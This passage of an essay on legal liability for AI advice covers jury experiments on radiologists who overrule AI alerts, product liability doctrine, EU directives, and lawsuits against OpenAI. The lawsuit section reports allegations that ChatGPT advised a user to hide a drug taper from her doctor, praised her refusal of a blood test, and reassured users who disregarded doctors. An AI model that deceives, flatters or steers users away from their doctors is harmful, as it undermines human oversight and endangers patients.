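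Her demand for an explanation is the most debatable condition. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials behind them. Berz answers that a drug has at least met clear standards of safety and efficacy, and that AI approval doesn't yet offer the same assurance. That is a good argument for tougher trials. But if an AI tool had passed trials as demanding as a drug's, it's hard to see why a family should lose its case because the tool's advice came without an explanation. Berz's analysis also leaves out generative AI, so it doesn't cover MAI-DxO, which runs on language models and has some of the most impressive results.

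Endorsement has better support, some of it from an example her opponents use. Froomkin and colleagues cite the automated defibrillator as a technology that quickly became the standard of care for first responders. The first articles on its clinical use appeared about a decade before the standard changed, but good results alone weren't enough to change it. It changed in 1988, when a working group of the American Heart Association endorsed the device. The United States has no exact equivalent of NICE, so specialty societies would probably decide whether to endorse AI, one use at a time.

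Endorsement can also come too early. Initial studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat would halve deaths during labor and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that hope, but Froomkin and colleagues report that malpractice verdicts based on the technology continued. So overruling an AI tool can become legally dangerous once the tool is part of the standard of care, even if it is no better than doctors. The tool may also remain part of that standard after new evidence undermines it.

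Berz therefore does more to postpone the override problem than to remove it. Once a tool meets her conditions, a doctor who rejects its advice needs a reason, such as evidence that the patient differs from those the tool was built for. "Mere unease" isn't enough. A doctor who follows the tool when other clinical signs contradict it may also be negligent. In either case, the doctor's best protection is to write down how she weighed the advice, but a doctor with a long queue of AI drafts doesn't have time to do that.

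The evidence is more mixed for the final step, in which hospitals leave diagnosis to the machine. In 2018 US regulators approved software that detects diabetic eye disease from a photograph without input from a doctor. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had already called for an end to training radiologists. Yet Froomkin and colleagues note that diagnostic radiology programs in 2017–2018 attracted their highest percentage of applicants since 2010.

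They also thought it "highly implausible if not far, far away" that an American patient would consult an AI directly for treatment without seeing even a primary care doctor, partly because of laws against practising medicine without a licence. People now ask chatbots how to change their medication, as Bowen Wan's parents say she did. Malpractice pressure on hospitals can't explain this, because OpenAI never had a supervising doctor to remove. The 2019 argument therefore doesn't cover the most widespread form of fully automated medical advice.

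### Jurors and a missed brain bleed

Even where the law is clear, its effect on doctors depends on juries and on settlements that lawyers base on guesses about juries. The most direct evidence on overrides comes from an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in NEJM AI in 2025 and described in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. The researchers asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a suit against a radiologist. Of these, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer.

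Each juror read one of five versions, chosen at random. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In the other four, an AI either missed the abnormality too or found it, and jurors either did or didn't learn the AI's error rate. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the plaintiff.

| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
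| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors learn that 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; jurors learn that 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist fared about 17 percentage points worse in the brain bleed case, and 13 or 14 points worse in the cancer case, after overruling a correct alert than with no AI. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, and says its size surprised the team. Each version had only about 130 readers, so gaps of less than about ten points could easily be chance, but the penalty in the brain bleed case is too large to dismiss as chance.

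Hindsight probably explains part of it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, even lay jurors can see it, and they find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. Usually the plaintiff's expert points it out long after the event, but an AI alert points it out to the radiologist before they sign the report. Some hospitals keep AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so the patient's lawyer can expect to find the alert.

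When the AI also missed the abnormality, jurors treated the radiologist about as they would have with no AI, and half or more still sided with the plaintiff. The hospital software's mistake did little to excuse the radiologist's, which is roughly what Elish would predict. But the researchers asked only about the radiologist, so we can't tell whether jurors would have preferred to blame the software's maker.

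### What error rates do for the defense

Telling jurors that half of the AI's alerts were false removed the penalty in the brain bleed case but made little difference in the cancer case. The researchers suspect that jurors saw the two illnesses differently.

Bernstein attributes the effect to people thinking of AI as magic and becoming more forgiving once they learn that it makes mistakes. That fits the figure for false alerts. It fits the other figure less well, because a machine whose all-clear is right 99% of the time sounds close to magic, yet telling jurors this also helped the radiologist. Jurors may have reasoned that if such a good machine missed the bleed, the bleed was hard to see.

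Statistics may help defendants more often than one would expect. Berz gives an example from breast screening, where 1% of the women have cancer and the test catches 90% of cancers but wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Out of 10,000 women, 90 get a correct alert and 891 get a false one, so about 91% of the alerts are false. An AI with the same accuracy would look impressive in marketing material, but a radiologist who dismissed one of its alerts would still have a reasonable statistical excuse.

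But the defense needs the figure to use that excuse. A hospital that never checked how its AI performed on its own patients may have nothing to show the jury except the alert. It could be worse off in England, where, Berz argues, courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records it had a duty to keep.

Even with this penalty, a hospital can lose fewer lawsuits by giving its radiologists AI. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses ten brain bleeds, all ten families sue, and each wins with the probability in the table. The hospital loses 5.6 cases on average. Now suppose an AI flags seven of those ten bleeds and the radiologist accepts five of the alerts. That leaves two overruled alerts and three bleeds that both missed, and the hospital loses about 3 cases. If the radiologist instead dismissed five of the seven alerts, the hospital would lose 5.1, still fewer than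 without the AI. This example uses made-up numbers and leaves out the cost of chasing false alerts, but it shows that a hospital's total bill can fall even when jurors punish each override severely, because there are fewer injuries to sue over.

The hospital's other option is to let the AI read the scans alone. For that, the table has no row.

### Jurors and a chemotherapy dose

An earlier experiment was more reassuring for doctors who use their own judgment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment that asked a national sample of US adults about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 milligrams. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version.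 Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher scores meaning less liability. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in 2023. They added 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts where American courts use juries. The average ratings were:

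| AI recommended | Physician | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

The physician who rejected standard advice, ignoring both the AI and normal practice, did worst in every group. The bottom row, where the AI correctly recommended something unusual but the physician stuck to standard care, is the better test of the override argument. According to the JAMA table, this physician isn't liable. Yet mock jurors in 2020 rated the decision slightly less reasonable than following the AI, and those in 2023 rated the two about equally. Standard care therefore gave less protection than it should under legal doctrine, but an average rating above the midpoint of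 the scale doesn't indicate a severe malpractice risk.

Tobia and colleagues took this as good news for medical AI, since scholars had feared that malpractice law would stop doctors from accepting unusual recommendations. But it also weakens a hospital's case for having reviewers. If agreeing with the AI is never much riskier than disagreeing and is sometimes much safer, doctors who worry about lawsuits will tend to agree, and a reviewer who always agrees doesn't prevent any injuries.

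Tobia and colleagues also predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. In the American results so far, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice instead shrank from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. This may not be a real trend, because the two studies recruited from different survey panels and Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their American participants. But the results don't support the idea that jurors are becoming harsher on doctors who reject AI advice.

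The dosing experiments can't show whether AI makes a physician worse off overall, because every version included an AI. They also concern the choice of a dose for a particular patient, which is a matter of judgment. Jurors may give doctors more leeway on that choice than on a missed brain bleed, which everyone later knows was on the scan. If so, the override penalty is mainly a problem for radiologists, pathologists and others whose work is to find abnormalities.

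### Reading the scan twice

In a second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether radiologists could avoid the penalty by changing their workflow. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous when the brain is bleeding, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

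All 282 participants read about the same mistake, but 142 were told that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The other 140 were told that the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. About 75% of the first group (106 people) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 53% of the second (74 people).

That is close to the 56% who sided with the plaintiff in the first experiment when the radiologist had no AI. Comparing across experiments is risky, but a first look without the AI seems to remove most of the penalty for overruling it. Jurors may have been punishing what looked like a careless dismissal. The double-read radiologist both looked more often and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. If the early opinion made the difference, a hospital could get much of the benefit by hiding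 the AI's result until the radiologist has recorded a first impression.

This is the best evidence so far that jurors reward something like meaningful oversight. Double reading may take longer, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*. If so, a hospital that bought AI to read more scans per radiologist would lose some of that gain. A radiologist who glances at the scan before opening the AI result might also get the same credit from a jury as one who studied it. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether double reading helps the defense when the AI misses the abnormality too.

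Radiologists can protect themselves more simply by never dismissing an alert. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the penalty for disagreeing with AI is too high, and that patients end up with extra tests and anxiety as a result. The pressure works in only one direction, because a radiologist who sees something on a scan that the AI called normal can order another test with little fear of a lawsuit. So the penalty mostly produces unnecessary follow-up, and it makes reviewers less useful while they remain on the payroll.

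### What the vignettes leave out

The participants in these experiments decided alone, after reading a short text. Real jurors deliberate, and if juries tend to reach the verdict most of their members favored at the start, deliberation would increase the penalty from about 17 percentage points among individuals to about 36 among juries. Twelve people drawn at random from a population in which 72.9% favor the plaintiff will start with a majority for the plaintiff about 92% of the time, compared with about 56% of the time if 56.3% of the population favor the plaintiff.

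Real jurors also hear experts. In a trial over an ignored alert, a defense expert would explain how often such alerts are false, and the plaintiff's expert would circle the bleed on a large screen. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge they don't know which side this would help. Many cases never reach trial, because the plaintiff can't find a suitable expert or the parties settle. Settlements reflect what lawyers expect a jury to do, so the percentages still matter. But the percentages measure how often jurors assign blame, and a hospital's insurer also needs to know how much money jurors would award.

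The defendant in all four experiments is a doctor, which is their biggest limitation for the argument about removing supervisors. None tests a case in which a hospital lets an AI read the scan alone, the AI misses the bleed, and the family sues the hospital. A hospital can therefore use the results to decide how its radiologists should work with AI, but not to judge whether it would be safer from lawsuits without them.

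The result could go either way. Jurors might be appalled that no person had looked at the scan. If more than 73% sided against the hospital, using no radiologist would be harder to defend than using one who overruled a correct alert. Or jurors might accept that the hospital had bought software that is wrong in only 1% of its all-clear results, and find in its favor more often than they did for radiologists. Such an experiment would also need a new question for the jury, because there would be no radiologist whose duty of care they could assess. Jurors would have to judge how the hospital chose and monitored its software, or whether the software was defective.

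## Product liability for advice given by software

The argument for removing supervisors assumes that people harmed by fully automated advice have weaker claims than a doctor's patients. Their lawyers usually plead both negligence and product liability against the company behind the software. Product liability is in theory the better claim because it doesn't require proof of carelessness, but the lawyers have to persuade a court that the software is a product, that it was defective, and that product liability covers their clients' kind of harm.

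### What makes a product defective

A product has a **manufacturing defect** when it leaves the factory different from the other units, like a bottle with a hairline crack. This category rarely fits a chatbot because every user gets the same model. Suits over software usually allege a **design defect**, which affects every copy, or a **failure to warn** of a danger that the maker knew or should have known about.

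In many states a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. This test is close to the Learned Hand formula, with the burden B being the cost of the alternative design plus any loss of usefulness. So a design claim often becomes an argument about what a sensible engineer would have done, even though strict liability isn't supposed to require proof of carelessness.

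California's rules favor plaintiffs more, which matters because OpenAI has its headquarters there and users sue it there. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), an injured person can win by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. She can also show that the design caused her injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Courts apply the consumer test only to products that ordinary people understand, such as ladders. It may not apply to chatbots, because some jurors will think of a chatbot as a search engine and others as something like a doctor.

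### A mushroom guide and a flight chart

These tests apply only if the thing that caused the harm is a product. A phone that burns its owner is clearly a product, but it is much less clear whether a sentence on the phone's screen advising the owner to stop taking a drug is one.

The leading American case against treating advice as a product is Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 1991. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher and lost. The court held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and worried that authors would stop sharing ideas if they were liable without fault for every mistake. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no duty to check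 the accuracy of what it publishes.

The same court had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about aeronautical charts. Aetna v. Jeppesen (1981) concerned a passenger plane that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The numbers on its chart were correct, but the chart's two views of the approach appeared to be drawn to the same scale, when one covered five times the distance of the other. The court treated the chart as a defective product. Brocklesby v. United States (1985) concerned a cargo plane that hit a mountain in Alaska, killing all six people on board. The court held the chart's publisher strictly liable, even though the error was in the government's landing procedure, which the chart reproduced accurately.

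The Winter court compared a chart to a compass because both are technical tools that people use directly, and said the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested that software might count as a product when it fails to produce the result for which its makers designed it.

A chatbot's schedule that lists a daily dose for each of the next 25 days is a lot like a chart, since the user follows it step by step and has no means of checking it. A chatbot's discussion of what might cause dizziness is more like the mushroom guide. If courts accept the comparison with charts, then under Brocklesby an AI company couldn't escape liability by saying that its model had learned the mistake from someone else's text.

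But courts called the charts products partly because the publisher mass-produced identical copies, whereas a chatbot writes its dosing schedule for one person. That makes the schedule look more like a professional service, and strict liability generally doesn't apply to services. An AI company might therefore argue that its chatbot provides a service, to avoid product liability, and that the chatbot isn't a doctor, to avoid malpractice liability. Even if both arguments succeeded, the company would still face ordinary negligence claims.

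### What Garcia v. Character Technologies decided

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is not about advice. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the company that runs the service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims.

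The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Bosman, Park and Robinson, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of such defects, so the claims could go ahead even though the harm came from words. She also found it plausible that the company owed users a duty of care, because the risks of such a humanlike system were foreseeable (Quinn Emanuel, *Artificial Intelligence Update*, 2026). Google stayed in the case as an alleged component supplier.

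At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. So Garcia never had to prove that the app was defective or caused her son's death. The judge also left the company's free speech defense open. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026). The case therefore ended without trial or appeal, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

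The line between the app and its ideas makes sense for a companion chatbot that teenagers can't stop using, but it is much harder to draw for medical advice. Suppose the epilepsy patient from the opening example asks one question, gets a polite but wrong schedule, and follows it. Her complaint is that the answer was wrong, not that the chatbot flattered her or kept her talking, and a court that follows Garcia might call the answer an idea within the app. She could reply that the company's design decisions produced the answer, since nobody wrote it. But that argument would make every sentence from a chatbot part of the product, and the Garcia ruling doesn't go that far.

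*Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (Tran, 2026) observes that plaintiffs who describe AI output as a product rather than speech avoid two strong defenses, the First Amendment and Section 230. They can also invoke the design and safety standards that apply to products. These advantages help explain why lawyers in health cases write so much about a chatbot's manner.

### Three suits over health advice

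Scott Winters, the former pastor who sued OpenAI in July 2026, had seen several doctors about chronic gut and pelvic problems and felt dismissed. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he started using ChatGPT in June 2024 and later gave it his X-rays and lab results. It allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. When he described dizzy spells, it allegedly told him to stay in his recliner and to consider his condition serious only after another eight to ten episodes. In July 2025 he told it that his groin was tender, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later he was in intensive care with blood clots in both lungs. The complaint says his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

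Winters brings eight claims, including defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and unlicensed practice of medicine. He also sues OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. ArentFox Schiff report that he wants the court to make ChatGPT refuse to diagnose or treat anyone, and to suspend ChatGPT Health, a newer product, until independent auditors have examined it.

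David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, sued in October 2026, alleging that he was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He says it helped him choose medications, told him how much to take and reassured him when he decided to disregard his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). He argues that this violated California law.

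The parents of Bowen Wan make the most detailed allegations about a drug. EconoTimes reports that Wan thought lamotrigine was affecting her speech, and she wanted to speak more fluently in job interviews because Amazon was eliminating her role. On 16 January 2026 she allegedly began following a ChatGPT plan to stop taking the drug over about 25 days. ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to mention the plan at a doctor's appointment on 29 January. When she turned down a blood test that would have shown her lamotrigine level, ChatGPT allegedly praised her. She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to the complaint, and the drug level in her blood was about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's normal range.

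The low level is consistent with Wan having followed the plan, but it can't show that she would have lived if she had stayed on the drug. It also isn't obvious that the plan was too fast. OpenAI could argue that 25 days was within the drug's US label, which recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks, by about half each week. Her parents have a stronger argument about the alleged advice to keep the plan from her doctor. The label's schedule is for patients who have a good reason to stop the drug, and a doctor might have told Wan that she didn't have one, or put her on another drug first. If the allegation is true, the chatbot gave advice without a supervisor and also helped to prevent her doctor from acting as one.

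OpenAI has responded to two of these suits in the press. A spokesman said of Winters' case that treating chatbots as the sole explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies them. The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) reports that the company also pointed to its terms of service, which say that ChatGPT is neither a medical device nor a substitute for professional care. The spokesman called the case over Wan's death heartbreaking and said that she had used an older version that is no longer available.

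No court has made findings in any of the three suits. Winters' case has joined a group of suits before one San Francisco court. The group began in February 2026 with twelve cases, mostly about delusions and suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). It is officially called "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but that title is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product.

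A recent California trial suggests that whether product liability covers software may matter less than the lawyers' efforts imply. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court had been unwilling to extend product liability to social media. If the San Francisco court takes the same view of ChatGPT, Winters could still win by proving that OpenAI was negligent.

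People who sue over a chatbot's advice also have an advantage over malpractice plaintiffs because a chatbot leaves a transcript, whereas a patient and a doctor often remember a consultation differently. Winters' complaint can quote the advice word for word. But a transcript also records the user's mistakes. California reduces a plaintiff's damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault, so OpenAI can cite Rosenthal's decision to disregard his doctor, or Wan's refusal of the blood test, to argue for lower damages.

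### What would a safer chatbot look like?

Where the law requires a safer alternative design, the plaintiff has to describe one that would have prevented the injury at a reasonable cost. An engineer can show where a car's badly placed fuel tank should have gone, but a language model's answers come from billions of numerical settings that nobody chose individually, so an expert can't point to the one that produced a dangerous answer. The company could retrain the model to handle that question better, but retraining may make other answers worse, and nobody can be sure how the retrained model would have replied in a conversation that had already gone on for months.

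Winters avoids this problem by proposing changes to the system around the model instead of the model itself. He alleges in his complaint that OpenAI could already end conversations automatically and did so for requests that infringed copyright, so it could have done the same in medical emergencies. This is a good argument that the alternative was technically possible, but the system would first have to detect the emergency, which is harder than detecting a request for song lyrics. According to ArentFox Schiff, researchers at Mount Sinai found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of genuine emergencies. Even when the system does detect an emergency, ending the conversation may be worse than telling the user to call an ambulance.

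A chatbot that refuses all questions about diagnosis and treatment would be simple to build, but it would lose much of what people use it for. Suppose a chatbot gives taper schedules to 10,000 people and one of them is seriously injured as a result. A ban would protect that person but inconvenience the other 9,999, which the company will say is too many. The plaintiff will answer that the others lose very little, because anyone on a prescription drug has a prescriber to ask. The plaintiff's argument seems stronger than the company's for tapering a seizure drug, but it is much weaker for a question about a sore throat, especially from someone who can't afford a doctor.

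Another possible design is a chatbot that asks more questions. ArentFox Schiff describe a randomized study from the Oxford Internet Institute in which more than 1,200 people used chatbots to work through medical scenarios. They chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than people using a search engine. When researchers gave the chatbots the full details, the chatbots diagnosed 94% of the cases correctly. Much of the error arose because users left out symptoms and the chatbots didn't ask about them. A plaintiff could argue from this that the defect was in how the chatbot conducted the conversation, which sounds more like a feature of the app than an idea within it.

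Newer models may be the most persuasive alternative design, because they have already been built. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant had 71% fewer factual problems in its health answers. California doesn't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove negligence, since that might discourage companies from making them. But its supreme court held in Ault v. International Harvester (1974) that this restriction doesn't apply to strict liability. So if ChatGPT counts as a product, OpenAI's statement that Wan used an outdated version could help her parents. They would still have to answer the objection that nobody knew how to build the better model when she was using the old one.

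Human review could also count as the safer design, but a court is unlikely to require it for a general chatbot. According to Winters' complaint, more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for medical advice. If doctors spent two minutes a week on each user, OpenAI would need about 190,000 doctors working full time. Courts tend to reject alternatives that amount to a different product, as a chatbot with that many doctors behind it would. Product liability may push a company to build a safer chatbot, but it gives little reason to hire people to check the answers.

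Failure to warn is the easier claim to plead and the cheaper one for a company to prevent. Winters alleges that the only standing warning was a small line saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. He also says that in 2024 the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor, but did so less and less as the conversations got longer. To win, he has to show that a better warning would have changed what he did, which may be difficult because he says he trusted the chatbot over family members who were urging him to get help.

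### Why a developer may want a doctor in between

Developers that sell to hospitals have a reason to keep a professional involved, which OpenAI lacks when it sells directly to the public. Under the **learned intermediary** rule, which nearly every state follows in some form, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device normally has to warn only the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can decide which risks matter to her.

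Suppose a developer warns doctors that its dosing software is unreliable for pregnant women. A doctor uses it on a pregnant patient anyway, and she is injured. If the learned intermediary rule applies, she can't sue the developer for failing to warn her, because it warned the doctor. She has to sue the doctor and the hospital that employs him. If the software gives advice directly to patients, the developer has to warn them itself, in words that they will notice and understand.

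The rule fits the view that companies use reviewers as shields, but only in the case of developers. It generally protects them against claims of failure to warn but not claims of defective design. Courts created it for drugs and devices that patients can get only through a doctor, and they have said little about whether it extends to software. In Perez v. Wyeth (1999), New Jersey's supreme court refused to apply it to a contraceptive that the maker had advertised directly to women.

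It is less clear whether the rule also rewards nominal oversight. A maker usually keeps its protection even if a doctor ignored an adequate warning. However, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, says that makers must warn patients directly if the makers have reason to know that doctors won't be in a position to reduce the risk. If a developer advertises that its software lets one doctor approve forty drafts an hour, the advertisement is good evidence that the developer had reason to know this.

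### Approved and cleared devices

Federal law can protect a developer much more completely. When Congress began regulating medical devices in 1976, it barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury's verdict under state tort law can count as such a requirement, and if it does, federal law preempts, or overrides, the patient's claim.

Whether a patient can sue the maker of a medical device for negligence or strict liability depends on how the device reached the market. Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during heart surgery. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines whether the device itself is safe and effective. The Supreme Court held that the patient couldn't sue the maker on either ground. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the pacemaker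 that failed had gone through clearance, a shorter process in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Court let that patient's claims go ahead because clearance mainly tests equivalence, not safety. According to Lohr, the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on an average approval and 20 hours on an average clearance.

Most medical AI devices in the United States have gone through clearance, so their makers generally can't claim preemption under Riegel. The 2018 software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor took another route, for new devices of moderate risk, where preemption is less settled. General chatbots have no such protection. OpenAI may avoid FDA regulation by saying that ChatGPT is not a medical device, but it also gives up any argument that FDA approval protects it.

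An AI system that diagnosed patients alone, with premarket approval, would be the clearest case of the law making automation cheaper. Its developer would be safe from most state claims without needing a doctor to bear the liability. Patients could still sue the developer if it had broken the FDA's requirements. They could also sue the hospital for using the system badly, because Riegel protects manufacturers, not hospitals. This arrangement would be better for patients than immunity granted without review, because the developer would first have to pay for a demanding one.

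### When the only injury is lost money

Bad legal or financial advice usually causes purely financial loss rather than physical harm. Under the **economic loss rule**, people generally can't recover such losses through product liability or ordinary negligence. Courts leave these losses mainly to contract law, partly because one mistake can cause financial harm to a practically unlimited number of people.

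A woman who loses a $200,000 injury claim because her lawyer gave her the wrong deadline for suing can sue the lawyer for malpractice. Malpractice law covers lost money because the lawyer had agreed to look after her interests, though she would have to show that she would have won the original case. If a chatbot had given her the wrong date, the economic loss rule would normally defeat a product liability claim because she lost only money, even if she could prove that the chatbot was a product and was badly designed.

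Her best alternative is probably negligent misrepresentation, the claim that Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada. American courts allow it for purely financial losses, but usually only against someone whose business is to supply information for a particular group of people to rely on in their transactions. A company that offers a chatbot specifically for tax returns might fit that description. The maker of a general chatbot would deny that it supplies information for that purpose, and would point to the line telling users to check important information. She could also sue for breach of contract, but the company wrote the contract and could have limited its liability there.

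State governments have more options. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims about safety, and their examples of harm include poor tax advice. A state that sues over misleading claims doesn't need to show that ChatGPT is a defective product. But these suits are about what the company told the public, and they don't replace a client's right to compensation when a particular answer is wrong.

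The premise that people harmed by fully automated advice have weaker claims is therefore much better supported in law and finance than in medicine. A law firm that replaced its lawyers with a chatbot would still owe duties to its clients, but a technology company that never had clients in the legal sense can give the same advice and face far less liability for the same mistake.

Psychological harm is in between. American courts are cautious about claims for mental suffering without physical injury, and the rules vary by state. Rosenthal's hospital stay may help his claim, though OpenAI could still dispute whether the law compensates his kind of injury.

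### The new European rules

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still debating. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet. It does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

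The injured person can sue the manufacturer, which for AI means the developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in Europe. Distributors and some online marketplaces are liable if they fail to identify a responsible company. A business that substantially modifies a product becomes liable as its manufacturer, so a clinic that retrained a model on its own data might count as one. A clinic that only uses the software does not count as a manufacturer, so patients have to sue it under national negligence or contract law.

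A doctor's involvement protects the developer less than it does in the United States. If a defect and the doctor's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer can only try to recover part of the money from the doctor afterwards. The doctor's involvement may still help the developer argue that the product wasn't defective. Whether it is defective depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect and on its foreseeable use, and software for trained doctors can reasonably require more knowledge of its users than software for patients.

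The directive also makes it easier to prove a case:

- A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

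The company can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defense. Even so, the rules directly address the problem Tschider described, that injured people can't see inside the system that harmed them. Winters would probably find it easier to prove a defect under these rules than under the tests most American states use.

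The directive covers some kinds of harm and not others:

| Harm | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if medically recognized |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the product itself and property used only for work |
| Lost or corrupted data | Yes, unless used for professional purposes |
| Purely financial loss | No |
| Discrimination or invasion of privacy | No |

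Europe has a case similar to the mushroom case. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps this distinction between a product and the information in it, and its preamble states that information is not a product. An AI company could therefore argue that its software worked as designed and only the information was wrong. This defense seems weaker than the newspaper's, because the newspaper only carried the advice, while an AI system generates it. No court has ruled on the argument yet, and liability for much of the medical advice chatbots give depends on it.

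In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to support claims based on fault, including claims for purely financial loss where national law allows them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. An investor in Europe who loses money by following a chatbot's bad advice therefore still depends on national law, and usually has to prove the company's fault without the help that the new Product Liability Directive gives to someone with a physical injury.

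## Platform immunity, free speech and disclaimers

Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice can have a valid claim and still lose because the company has a good defense. The company might argue that federal law makes it immune, that the Constitution protects the chatbot's answers as speech, or that the user agreed to take the risk. Clinics and law firms can rarely use these arguments when a patient or client sues over bad advice. If chatbot companies can, fully automated advice may be cheaper for them than advice with human supervision, no matter how often it is wrong.

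### Who created the information?

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". This protection does not cover information the service helped to create, because the law defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

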